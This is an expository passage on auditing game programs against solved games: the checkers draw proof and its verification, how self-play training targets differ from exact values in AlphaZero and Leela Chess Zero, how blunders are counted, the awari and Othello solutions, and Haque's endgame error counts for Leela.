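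Bounds can sometimes settle whether a move was a mistake, meaning a move that worsens the game-theoretic value for the side that plays it. Take the results that the proof leaves open for the player who is moving, before the move and after it:

- if the best result still open after the move is worse than the worst result open before it, the move was a mistake;
- if the worst result open after the move is at least as good as the best result open before it, the move was correct;
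- otherwise the proof doesn't decide.

The last case occurs on the first move. The starting position is a draw, and 09-13 is correct because it keeps the draw. Each of Black's other six first moves gives Black at most a draw, and an auditor cannot tell from these 19 openings which of those moves, if any, lose.

White's replies to 09-13 have a similar problem. After 22-17 Black has only one legal move, and it draws, so 22-17 is correct. After 21-17 the proof shows that Black can draw with 05-09. But Black has other moves, and if one of them wins, 21-17 is a mistake. The team had no reason to check those moves, because they only needed to show that Black could at least draw.

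A move that is proven to lose may still not be a mistake. After 12-16 24-19, Black's move 09-13 loses. Black's other six moves are each worth at most a draw, and the proof doesn't show that any of them draws. If they all lose, the position was already lost for Black and 09-13 was not a mistake.

In every line of the proof tree, one side plays the moves that the proof selected and the other side may play any legal move, including ones that no sensible player would make. An auditor who tests a program on a sample of these positions could therefore find an error rate quite different from the program's error rate in ordinary games.

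A strong solution would settle the remaining positions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that storing one would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, which was impractical in 2007. They couldn't store their own proof in full either. They kept only the top of the tree, and when someone followed a line past its end, a solver recomputed the rest in about two minutes per search. Outsiders can no longer do this on the project's website, where the University of Alberta's *World Man-Machine Checkers Champion* page now labels the links for querying the databases and viewing the proof "Disabled".

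### Checking the proof

A computation that runs for years on many machines will have hardware faults. While building the nine- and ten-piece databases, the team had a faulty processor, bad memory and a disk crash. They attached a check number to every block of data and compared every copied file with the original, which exposed a bad copy at least once a month. After finishing each part of the databases, they tested whether its values agreed with one another and with earlier results, which took about 40% of the running time.

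In October 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice completed their own eight-piece databases, and comparing them with Chinook's showed that a few thousand of Chinook's values were wrong. The wrong values had passed every test because they were consistent with one another. Schaeffer and colleagues learned of the error before they began the nine-piece computation. In 2004 they wrote that they did not know whether the new databases were correct and hoped that someone would repeat the work.

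Gilbert did much of the checking. By 2005 he had confirmed the nine-piece databases and 30% of the ten-piece ones with his own program. He built his ten-piece database on four home computers in less than a year, according to The Checker Maven's *10-Piece Endgame Database Now Available*. It covers positions with at most five pieces on each side. About three quarters of all ten-piece positions are more lopsided, such as six pieces against four. A two-piece lead is usually decisive in checkers, so an error in the values for those positions would probably not affect the proof of the draw. It could still mislead an auditor who tested a program on them.

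The forward search has had less outside checking. A second solver recomputed many of the results for the White Doctor, but it came from the same project. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the proof with 428 positions from a standard checkers book and found no disagreements. They admit that this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the proof didn't contain some of the positions and had only bounds for others.

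*Checkers Is Solved* also argues that if a position 40 plies from the start has the wrong value, the chance that this changes the value of the whole game is "vanishingly small", because the players could usually have chosen a different move earlier. This is a good argument that checkers is a draw, but it is less useful to an auditor, who needs the value of that particular position to be right. It also assumes that errors are isolated, whereas a bug in the program could affect positions throughout the tree.

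The handling of repeated positions is one place where such a bug could do damage. The proof counts repetition as a draw, and a search may reach the same position by different routes. If the search stores "draw" for a position because one route led to a repetition, then reuses that value on a route where nothing repeats, the value may be false. The team developed a new algorithm to prevent this. A fault in that algorithm could create false draws in many places, and so might support the result the team expected.

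Schaeffer told Chang that the result is a computational proof and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof", since nobody can check every calculation. Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist at Maastricht University who had seen the details, told Scientific American that his confidence in the result was "close to 100 percent", partly because Schaeffer had never published anything untrue. That confidence seems reasonable for the draw, which top players had expected for decades. A sceptic could still ask another team to repeat the forward search with its own solver, as Gilbert did for the databases.

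## What training on game results teaches, and how mistakes are counted

AlphaZero's network learns from games between two copies of an imperfect program. The results of these games can differ from exact tablebase values, even when the training works as intended.

### The average result of self-play

Training compares the network's value estimate v and policy p for a position with two records from a self-play game: z, the final result for the player to move (+1, 0 or −1), and π, the share of visits that the search gave each legal move. Silver and colleagues combine the errors in one formula, the *loss*, which training tries to make as small as possible:

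l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual and the predicted result;
- −Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over the legal moves a, is smallest when the policy matches the search's shares;
- c‖θ‖² penalises large network weights θ, which discourages the network from memorising single examples.

Suppose self-play reaches the same won position ten times, and the player to move wins seven of the games and draws three. If the network gives the exact value, +1, the squared error is 0 in seven games and 1 in three, an average of 0.30. If it gives 0.7, the squared error is 0.09 in seven games and 0.49 in three, an average of 0.21. So training pushes the network away from the correct answer and towards 0.7.

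The same holds for any set of results, because the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (z − v)² = (average of z − v)² + variance of z

The network cannot change the variance, which depends only on the games. The other part of the error is zero when v equals the average result, so Silver and colleagues describe v as an estimate of the expected result from position s, written E[z|s].

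The player that produces the games in this average changes during training. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, drew its training positions at random from the latest rounds of self-play. AlphaZero also plays more weakly in training than it would in a match, because it chooses moves partly at random and adds noise to the policy at the start of each search so that unlikely moves are sometimes tried.

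In a won position, the average self-play result equals the exact value only if the side with the win wins every game from there. The play doesn't have to be perfect, since a player can throw away a win and get it back when the opponent errs. Likewise, a lost position must end in a loss every time. A drawn position can average 0 without a single draw if each side wins half of the games, so an average of 0 doesn't show that the program can hold the draw. Perfect play by both sides would make all the averages exact.

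A program can play perfectly with inexact values if its estimates put the moves in the right order. For example, if it estimates 0.6 after every winning move and 0.2 after every drawing move, it will still choose a win.

### When a draw looks better than a win

The averages can also put moves in the wrong order. Suppose a player can move to either of two positions. The first is won, but the player wins only 70% of self-play games from it and draws the rest, so its average is 0.7. The second is a draw with perfect play, but the opponent makes a mistake and loses in 80% of games and draws the rest, so its average is 0.8. A network that has learned both averages perfectly rates the second position higher, and a program that follows these estimates moves to a drawn position when it could have moved to a won one.

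More training on the same games wouldn't help, since the estimates already match the results. The estimates improve only if the play improves. As the program learns to defend the drawn position, the average result there falls towards 0, and as it learns to convert the won position, the average result there rises towards 1. Searching far enough ahead to reach checkmate can also correct the choice, because the program then uses the result under the rules instead of an estimate.

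The program's choice is sensible when it plays a copy of itself, because it scores more points from the drawn position. It scores no points from that position against an opponent with a tablebase.

Haque found that Leela Chess Zero ranks moves this way in a position with White's king and pawn against Black's king and rook. Its network valued the position at 0.9144 after a king move that only draws, and at 0.8501 after one that wins. These values alone don't show that self-play results caused the error, because the network may instead have learned the averages badly for these two positions.

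Leela's separate outputs for win, draw and loss don't remove the problem. In the example, a network with these outputs would learn a 70% chance of winning the won position and an 80% chance of winning the drawn one, so the drawn position would still rank higher.

The separate outputs show how much two draws can differ. In one drawn game between Leela and Stockfish, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's network gave a draw less than a 50% chance until move 50. In another drawn game, Leela's network predicted a draw from early on. The positions in both games may have had an exact value of 0, but the players had many more chances to go wrong in the first game.

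A developer can bring the training targets closer to the exact values by correcting game results before training. Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* (2018) describes an experiment in which the server searched each game for positions with five or fewer pieces immediately after a capture or pawn move. It looked up their value in a tablebase and assigned that result to all the earlier positions in the game. If a player reached a won endgame and then spoiled it, the positions leading up to the endgame still counted as wins, but the rescoring did not correct for mistakes made before the endgame.

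According to Leela Chess Zero's *whats going on with training* (2019), a network with extra training on results corrected by seven-piece tables won the fifteenth season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Such a network has learned partly from exact values, so an auditor studying what self-play alone teaches has to check how the network was trained.

### What the policy learns

The result z doesn't appear in the policy's part of the loss. If the search gives one move 60% of its visits and another 40%, the policy that minimises the loss gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, whoever wins the game. Results affect the policy only indirectly. They train the value estimates, the value estimates guide the search, and the search's visits train the policy.

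An error in the value estimates can therefore spread to the policy. If the network overrates a difficult draw, the search visits it more often, and the policy learns to choose it. But the policy can be right where the value estimate is wrong. Near the end of a game, a search of 800 simulations may find a forced mate and put most of its visits on the winning move. The policy learns that move, even if the value estimate for the position is still low because earlier versions of the program often failed to win from there. Haque found positions where Leela's policy favored the right move but its value estimates favored a wrong one.

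### Where to expect errors

Training should leave more errors in positions that self-play rarely reaches. If a position occurs only once, its training target is the result of that game, so one bad game may label it a draw even though the program would usually win from there. If a position never occurs, the estimate depends on how well the network generalises from similar ones. Self-play can also preserve these errors, because the program tends to avoid winning positions that the network underrates and so plays few games that could correct the estimate. The random choices in training reduce this effect but don't remove it.

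Haque measured a link between rarity and error in chess endgames, but she had no direct count of how often each position came up in training. Researchers who train programs from scratch on small solved games can record how often each position occurs.

Long or narrow wins should also cause trouble. Call a move critical if the program could spoil the win there, and suppose it always has the same chance of choosing correctly. If a spoiled win never comes back, these are its chances of winning the game:

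| Chance of keeping the win at each critical move | 10 critical moves | 30 critical moves | 50 critical moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 8% |

A program that errs only once in a hundred critical moves would thus give a won position with 50 such moves a value of about 0.6, if its estimate matched its results. It could easily give a higher value to an easier position that is only drawn. The number of critical moves matters more than the length of the win, since a long win with many good moves at every turn may be safe. Length still has some effect, because AlphaZero's training counts very long games as draws and the 50-move rule turns other slow wins into draws. The average result can therefore be below 1 even if the winning side never makes a losing move.

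Once a program wins two positions every time, training on results does not favour the faster win. A mate on the next move and a mate in forty both have the target +1. The program may then move its pieces around without making progress, which Leela's developers call "shuffling". In practice, training usually does favour faster wins to some extent, because self-play moves are partly random and a shorter game leaves fewer chances for a mistake, but this effect disappears when nearly every move wins.

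Leela's developers responded by adding another output, the *moves left head*, which predicts how much longer the game will last. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), they hoped it would make the search take shorter routes to a win, and that using it during self-play would teach the network to avoid shuffling even when the search didn't use the new output. The output learns from the length of self-play games, so like the value estimate it describes how the program plays, and it can differ a lot from the depth to mate in a tablebase.

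### What counts as a mistake

Haque counts a move as a mistake only if it worsens the game-theoretic value, so a winning move that makes the mate take forty moves longer is still correct. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) use the same definition for human players in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, and call these mistakes *blunders*. An audit that counts mistakes this way can find errors in rare or narrow positions, but it cannot detect a preference for slow wins. Haque and her co-authors suggest studying that preference separately, by checking how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from mate, and how often it then runs into the 50-move rule.

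The definition also treats all drawing moves alike. Anderson and colleagues point out that one drawing move may be much harder for the opponent to answer than another, and that choosing the harder one, known as *speculative play*, could win more games. Training on results encourages speculative play. When no move wins, a program that plays this way will score better than one that ignores how hard each drawing move is to answer, though an audit finds no mistakes by either. The same habit leads to a mistake when the program chooses a difficult draw over a win.

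An auditor can test the value estimates as well as the moves, but the two tests may give different results. Suppose a network gives 0.4 after a winning move and 0.1 after a drawing one. The estimate for the win is poor, but the program chooses the right move. If the network gives 0.96 after the winning move and 0.97 after the drawing one, the program chooses the wrong move even though the estimate for the win is nearly exact.

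Errors in value estimates are also less clearly defined. An estimate of 0.7 for a won position may be a correct forecast of self-play results. The auditor can measure the estimate's distance from the exact value, or choose a cut-off such as 0.5 and treat every estimate above it as a predicted win, but the error rate then depends on the cut-off. Haque's error rates count only mistakes in moves.

### Which positions to test

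In many positions the player cannot make a mistake. If the position is lost, every move loses, and in an endgame with king and bishop against king, every move draws. Haque therefore tests only positions where the legal moves lead to at least two different results. Anderson and colleagues leave out lost positions and positions without a possible blunder, which amounts to the same rule. Excluding these positions can raise the error rate. A program that makes 4 mistakes in 1,000 positions has an error rate of 0.4%, but if a mistake was possible in only 400 of them and only those are counted, the rate is 1%.

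Haque groups the remaining positions by *decision depth*. In a won position, this is the depth to mate, counted in single moves. In a drawn position, she finds how long the opponent needs to force mate after each losing move and takes the largest number.

Her example has a king and queen on each side. White's king is on h6 and White's queen is on a7, where it checks the black king on a1. Black's queen is on b5. Black has five legal moves:

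| Black's move | Result for Black | Single moves to mate |
|---|---|---|
| king to b1 | draw | none |
| king to b2 | draw | none |
| queen to a4 | loss | 15 |
| queen to a5 | loss | 15 |
| queen to a6 | loss | 17 |

The decision depth is 17, but a human player can reject the queen moves without looking 17 moves ahead, since White can take the queen immediately. Decision depth measures the distance to the end of the game, where the result is proven. The right move may be obvious much earlier, so decision depth is only a rough guide to difficulty.

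An auditor also has to choose which positions to test. Haque generates every legal position in an endgame, counting mirror images once, and gives each the same weight. Anderson and colleagues take positions from recorded games, so common positions count many times and most legal positions don't appear. Haque's method is better for finding gaps in what a program has learned, including errors in positions that games seldom reach, while sampling from games gives a better measure of how many points the errors lose. A contributor to the Leela mailing list, in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, calls endgames with queens the network's real problem but thinks they are too rare to matter much in practice. A test of all legal positions would give those endgames much more weight than a sample from games would.

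Positions generated for a test also lack a game history. AlphaZero's network takes in the last eight positions of the game, the number of repetitions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, so a generated position gives it an input that differs from most of those in its training.

### Blunder potential

Error rates from different sets of positions are hard to compare, because blunders make up a larger share of the legal moves in some positions than in others. Anderson and colleagues call this share the *blunder potential*, β = b/n, where n is the number of legal moves and b is the number that are blunders. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen move is a blunder. In the example with two queens, β is 3/5, or 0.6. A program that errs in 1% of such positions has learned much more than one that errs in 1% of positions where β is 0.02, since random play would err in only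 2% of the latter.

They tested the measure on two collections of human games, using tablebases for positions with up to six pieces. About 200 million online amateur games yielded 24.6 million positions in which the player to move wasn't already lost, and about one million international tournament games yielded another 880,000. In both groups, the share of blunders rose steadily with β.

A simple model roughly fits both curves. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, which gives a blunder rate of b / (c(n − b) + b). The best fit was about c = 15 for the amateurs and c = 100 for the tournament players. The model then gives these rates:

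| Blunder potential | Random moves | Amateurs (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

If an auditor tested the tournament players at β = 0.9 and the amateurs at β = 0.5, the amateurs would appear to be the better players. In the actual data, players rated 2700 blundered more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups played under different conditions, but within the amateur games, an increase of 0.2 in β also outweighed a rating difference of 600 points.

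Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders. They built a set of 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on blunder potential alone were 73% accurate, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time remaining. Adding more information about the moves available to the player and the opponent raised accuracy to 75%, and including ratings and time as well did not improve it further.

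Skill still matters, since ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy when the comparison was between decisions in the same position. Ratings did poorly in the larger test because the positions differed from one another much more than the players did. This makes it risky for an audit to compare two programs on different endgames without a baseline.

Blunder potential (β) counts every legal move equally, however tempting it is. A position with one sound move has a high β even if that move is an obvious recapture. Anderson and colleagues considered that such positions might be easy, but found that amateurs blundered more often as the number of wrong moves increased, so β still predicted blunders on average. In some common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, although they had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. An auditor who knows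 only how many legal moves a position has and how many are blunders could not identify these positions in advance.

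## Recorded games and predictions checked after a solution

Once researchers have strongly solved a game, they can look up every move in previously recorded games, including the opening moves. They did this for awari, an African sowing game, using games from a computer tournament played two years before the solution.

### Awari programs replayed against the database

In awari, each player has a row of six pits, and each pit starts with four stones. A player empties one of their pits and drops the stones one by one into the following pits. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures them, along with the stones in any pits directly before it that also hold two or three. Whoever captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins.

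*Awari is Solved* (Romein and Bal, 2002) reports that awari is a draw. The retrograde analysis took 51 hours on 144 processors. The resulting database gives the final score under perfect play. For example, a score of +4 means the first player can win 26–22. The database therefore also shows how many stones a bad move loses.

The solution showed that three replies to the usual first move draw, although players had expected only one to avoid a loss. It also showed that several openings they had considered drawn lose.

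Romein and Bal then replayed the eight games between the programs Marvin and Softwari at the 2000 Computer Olympiad, which Marvin had won 4.5–3.5. Both programs had an opening book of prepared moves and exact databases for positions with up to 34 stones. The games stopped once 34 or fewer stones remained, because both programs would have played perfectly from there. All the moves Romein and Bal checked are thus from the harder part of the game.

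Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if another move would have led to a better final score. Marvin chose a right move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites these figures and says people had assumed both programs were almost perfect. Romein and Bal had also expected better, though they thought the programs "did not play badly". From average losses of 0.27 points per move for Marvin and 0.25 for Softwari, they estimated that either program would lose to the database by about 27–21.

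A wrong move in this sense is not always a mistake that changes the result. A program that could win by six stones and plays a move that wins by two has still kept the win. The scores that Romein and Bal printed beside the moves make it possible to count both kinds of error, treating a lead of even one stone as a win, as they do:

| Game | Result | Marvin: wrong moves | Marvin: mistakes | Softwari: wrong moves | Softwari: mistakes |
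|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marvin won | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Softwari won | 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | draw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | draw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | draw | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | draw | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | draw | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Marvin won | 13 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | | 34 | 15 | 26 | 15 |

Each program made 194 moves and the same number of mistakes, about 8% of its moves. Softwari looks better if every lost stone counts, but most of Marvin's extra wrong moves came in game 2, when it was already losing and fell further behind.

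In game 8, Marvin made 13 wrong moves and still won, because ten of them only reduced its lead. The other three let Softwari equalise, but each time Softwari made a mistake within two moves. The original tournament report said that Softwari was at least two stones behind for the rest of the game after its sixth move. It also criticised one of Marvin's moves that the database shows was correct, and the move it suggested instead would have lost Marvin a point.

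Nineteen of the 60 wrong moves came no later than the program's last move from its opening book, and the earliest came on move 3. These errors reveal faults in the books but provide little evidence of how well the programs judged positions during play.

Romein and Bal don't say whether the programmers wrote the two evaluations by hand or trained them, so the error rates can't be used as evidence about learned evaluations. The programs' searches also used exact values quite early in the game. Lincke and Marzetta (2000), in *Large Endgame Databases with Limited Memory Space*, found that a search 18 plies deep from the starting position reaches positions with 14 or more captured stones over 15% of the time. Those positions have at most 34 stones left, so they were in both programs' databases. The replay therefore doesn't show whether a wrong move after the opening came from a bad evaluation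 or from a search that stopped too soon.

Researchers were trying to build learned evaluations for awari at the time. *Learning from Perfection* (van Rijswijck, 2001) describes work on giving a program called Bambam an evaluation that uses no human expertise. Bambam didn't play in the eight games.

The replay shows that strong programs made errors in real games, and how much worse those errors made their positions. It is less useful for estimating how often the programs would err in other positions. All eight games began with the same two moves, and the two longest games account for 39 of the 60 wrong moves. Two of the shorter games contain no errors, so a few more games of either kind could have changed the percentages. A serious weakness could also go unnoticed if the programs' moves never led to positions that exposed it.

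### Which awari the database solved

Awari's rules differ from country to country, so the database gives exact answers for only one version. Romein and Bal used the version that computer scientists had used since 1991. Mancala World, a wiki about these games, describes two differences between that version and oware tournament rules. In the computer version, a repeated position ends the game and the players divide the remaining stones equally, which can give each of them half a stone. The computer version also forbids a move that leaves the opponent unable to reply, unless there is no other choice. International oware allows such a move but gives the player no capture for it.

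The rules on the International Computer Games Association's page *Computer Olympiad 2000* match the solved version on repeated positions. When the opponent's row is already empty, a player must make a move that lets the opponent play next, but the rules are less clear about captures that empty the row. If the tournament allowed such captures, the database could give the wrong value for a move in a position where such a capture was available. Romein and Bal mention no such case.

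The wiki also reports a more serious complaint from Víktor Bautista i Roca, an oware expert and one of the wiki page's authors, who claimed that the database gave wrong answers for several endgames. The page concludes that the solution is not valid, but it doesn't list the positions. It also says that further research seems impossible because the websites with the claim and the database have both gone offline. However, Romein, Bal and Kees Verstoep deposited the database as a dataset in 2024, according to the university record for *Solving the Game of Awari using Parallel Retrograde Analysis* (2003), a longer paper on the solution. Anyone with the disputed positions could now check them, but would first need to rule out a difference in the rules as the cause.

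Bautista i Roca had earlier used the database to check a game between two human masters, Trevor Simon and Ibrahim Abubakar. More than 95% of their moves were perfect, a higher share than for either program. This doesn't show that the masters were better than the programs, because it was one game under slightly different rules and the figure covers all its moves, whereas the programs' games stopped with 34 stones left.

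### A checkers verdict that lasted 97 years

Checkers researchers had exact answers for many endgames long before they proved that the whole game is a draw. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes how one such answer ended an old dispute. In 1800, a checkers journal published a position and argued that White could win it. Other players disagreed, and over the next century they published analyses, some of them hundreds of moves deep. A paper in 1900 convinced them that White wins, and the position became known as the "100-year Position".

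In 1997 the checkers grandmaster Don Lafferty asked Jonathan Schaeffer to confirm the result with Chinook. The program found a draw in a split second. When Lafferty looked at its analysis, he saw that the accepted proof had an error on the third move, which dozens of experts had missed.

The quick answer probably came from Chinook's eight-piece databases. Discover isn't reliable on the technical details, since it also claims that Chinook has examined every possible position in checkers. But Lafferty could follow the refutation himself, so the correction doesn't rest only on trust in the program.

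The story shows that experts can share an error for generations when they rely on the same analysis. It doesn't show how often they misjudge endgames, because Lafferty asked about a position famous for being difficult.

### Learned checkers programs

Checkers programs have long used learned evaluations. Arthur Samuel's program improved its evaluation by playing against itself. Anaconda, also known as Blondie24, used neural networks evolved by keeping and varying the more successful ones. In 2001, researchers used *temporal-difference learning* to relearn the weights in Chinook's evaluation. This method adjusts the estimate for a position towards the estimates for later positions in the game.

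These programs are known mainly for their results in games and matches, such as the win against Nealy that made Samuel's program famous. Such results don't show which positions a program misjudged.

An auditor could use the checkers databases to make this check for any position with ten pieces or fewer. The auditor would have to turn off the program's own database lookups, or the test would partly compare the databases with themselves. The relearned version of Chinook would be particularly useful to test, because the auditor could run the same search with the old weights and the new ones. Any difference in the number of mistakes would then come from the weights.

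### Edax's predictions and the Othello proof

In Othello, the predictions came before the proof used to test them. Two players take turns placing stones on a 64-square board. Each new stone must trap at least one opposing stone in a straight line between itself and another stone of the same player, and the trapped stones change color. The player with more stones at the end wins, and the score is the difference in stones.

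Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced that the game is a draw with perfect play. The proof uses Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, which combines an evaluation with alpha-beta search. Othello has about 10^28 possible positions, so Takizawa used Edax's predictions to choose which ones to solve:

1. Takizawa listed all positions with 50 empty squares in which the player to move has a legal move, counting mirror images and rotations once. There were 2,958,551 of them.
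2. Edax searched each position for ten seconds and predicted its score. Positions close to a draw got more time.
3. An algorithm selected 2,587 of these positions. If Edax was right about all of them, the starting position had to be a draw.
4. To test the predictions, Takizawa continued to positions with 36 empty squares, which a modified version of Edax could search to the end of the game.

Like Chinook's scores in the checkers proof, Edax's predictions guided which move to try first. A wrong prediction could slow the search but not make the result false.

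All 2,587 predictions were correct, but this doesn't establish Edax's general error rate, because the algorithm chose fewer than one in a thousand of the listed positions, and chose them for their usefulness in the proof. The test is also weak evidence that Edax predicted the right number of stones. To save time, the searches looked for exact scores only from −1 to +1 or from −3 to +3. If Edax predicted a win by 20 stones, the search could stop once it had proved a win, even if the true margin was much smaller.

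The predictions also came from at least ten seconds of search, so they test Edax's search and evaluation together. At 36 empty squares, Takizawa's program relied much more on the evaluation alone. If Edax's evaluation put one side more than ten stones ahead, the program used that number without searching further. Otherwise it searched two moves ahead. The program used these estimates only to help choose positions, which Edax then solved by searching to the end of the game.

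Some of the exact results differed from the estimates. In those cases, the program recorded the correct result, worked out which positions the proof now needed, and had Edax solve those too. It repeated this until the proof was complete, after solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Takizawa doesn't give the share of estimates that were wrong, but the raw results are public, so another researcher could recreate the estimates and compare them with the proven results.

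The Othello proof is less well established than the one for checkers. According to *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, nobody had yet peer-reviewed or reproduced the work. Takizawa argues that computing errors are unlikely to have changed the result, since most of the calculations ran on machines with error-correcting memory. That protects against faulty hardware but not software bugs. Takizawa has published the programs as well as the results, which should make an independent check easier.

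Edax's evaluation is probably learned, since Takizawa suggests "retraining" it. Buro's *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* describes how an earlier Othello program, Logistello, learned its evaluation. Logistello adds up weights for combinations of simple board features, and a computer sets the weights to minimize the squared error. Logistello beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997.

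Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation makes large, systematic errors in positions that are unlikely to occur in real games. The indirect evidence is that much of the computing time went to positions where the evaluation gave one side a clear advantage, and Edax took unusually long to solve some of them. A wrong evaluation would explain this, because alpha-beta search is slow when it tries bad moves first, but some of these positions may simply be hard to search. As in checkers, the proof had to cover such unlikely positions. Replaying tournament games would miss most of these errors, since good players seldom reach such positions.

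## Leela Chess Zero tested on complete chess endgames

Haque tested Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) on complete chess endgames in her master's thesis at the University of Alberta. She published the three- and four-piece results with Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller. At its best setting, the program made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. It did worse in the only five-piece endgame she tried. In a few positions, search led the program to replace a correct move with a wrong one.

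### Two networks from one training run

Volunteers' computers play Lc0's training games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Each computer downloads the latest network, plays both sides of a game with it and uploads the result. The server trains a new network after receiving a certain number of games. In July 2019, *End of era* (crem, 2019) announced a new training run called T60, which had produced more than 10,000 networks by October 2021.

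Haque tested two networks from Leela's T60 run. The early network, number 600060, came after only 60 updates from random play and was rated 1717 on the run's own scale. The strong network, number 608927, was rated 3062 and was the best T60 network up to 2 May 2021. That scale doesn't match human ratings, but as an indication of the early network's level, Lichess' *Learn with Leela!* reports that the run's 25th network played at about 1700–1800 on the site, an amateur rating.

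The strong network is also larger, with 30 blocks of layers with 384 filters each, compared with 24 blocks with 320 in the early one. The number of weights grows roughly with the number of blocks times the square of the number of filters, so the strong network has about 1.8 times as many. Haque attributes the difference between the two to training, but some of it may come from size. She also writes that the early network lacked separate outputs for win, draw and loss, although crem lists them among the features T60 started with.

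She chose nine endgames. In three of them one side has only a king (KPk, KQk and KRk), and in the other six each side has one piece or pawn besides its king. She left out four-piece endgames where only one side can win, and those where wins are extremely rare, such as bishop against bishop. She also left out endgames with a king and two other pieces against a bare king, so the study doesn't test mate with bishop and knight, which many human players find difficult.

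In each endgame, she kept only the positions where the choice of move matters. Lc0 0.27 chose a move in each position, first without search and then with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. For comparison, T60's self-play averaged about 800 simulations per move, with fewer for obvious moves and more for complicated ones.

Haque changed two default settings. She switched off a feature that stops examining unpromising moves early, because AlphaZero doesn't have it, and ran the search on a single processor thread so that repeated tests would give the same moves. Testing all four settings on KQkq took 30 days.

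### Mistakes with and without search

These are the numbers of mistakes in each endgame:

| Endgame | Positions | Early network, no search | Early network, 1,600 simulations | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 400 simulations | Strong network, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 390 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| KQk | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KRk | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
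| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 4,429 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 1,547 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 644 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 19,066 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 18,756 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 35,549 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| All four-piece | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 79,991 | 47,581 | 714 | 89 |

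Without search, the early network chose a wrong move in 10% of the four-piece positions and the strong network in 0.23%. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made about one mistake in 232,000 positions. Search reduced the early network's mistakes by a factor of 26 and the strong network's by a factor of 535.

Whether training or search helps more depends on the endgame. In total, the early network with 1,600 simulations made more mistakes than the strong network without search, but it made fewer in KQkr (1,547 compared with 4,011) and slightly fewer in KPkp.

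The study doesn't report how often a random player would err, which makes it hard to compare one endgame with another, but the early network can serve as a rough substitute. Its error rates were similar in the two endgames, at 7% of the KRkr (rook against rook) positions and 10% of the KPkp (pawn against pawn) positions. The strong network without search erred in 0.01% of the KRkr positions and 0.44% of the KPkp positions. By then, T60 had almost eliminated mistakes in KRkr but had made much less progress in KPkp.

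Haque also separates won positions from drawn ones, but her figures for KPkq and KPkr don't fit the counts above. For example, they put the strong network's error rate in won KPkr positions at 0.4% with 400 simulations, which would mean thousands of mistakes, and it made 196. In the other four-piece endgames, the raw policy's error rates were:

| Endgame | Won positions | Drawn positions |
|---|---|---|
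| KQkq | 0.296% | 0.027% |
| KRkr | 0.023% | 0.004% |
| KPkp | 0.439% | 0.445% |
| KQkr | 0.153% | 2.01% |

She concludes that wins are usually harder to play than draws. The clear exception is queen against rook, where the queen normally wins. Draws are harder there because they make up only 3.5% of all legal positions, so the network has to recognise an unusual case.

These counts don't measure style. In April 2020 a contributor to *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* wrote that Lc0's endgame play had become really good but was ugly, because the program gives pieces away when it predicts that this won't change the result.

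### A five-piece endgame

To see whether the results hold with more pieces, Haque tested KQRkq, in which White has an extra rook. The longest forced mate in this endgame takes 131 single moves. Looking up every position would have taken about 82 days of processor time, so she drew a random 1% sample. It contained 830,716 positions where the choice of move matters. She used only the strong network, with these error rates:

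| Simulations | Won positions | Drawn positions | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.137% | 5.186% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

Even the lowest overall mistake rate corresponds to about 230 mistakes, so its sampling error is only about 13% of the rate in either direction. As in KQkr, one side has much more material and draws are harder than wins.

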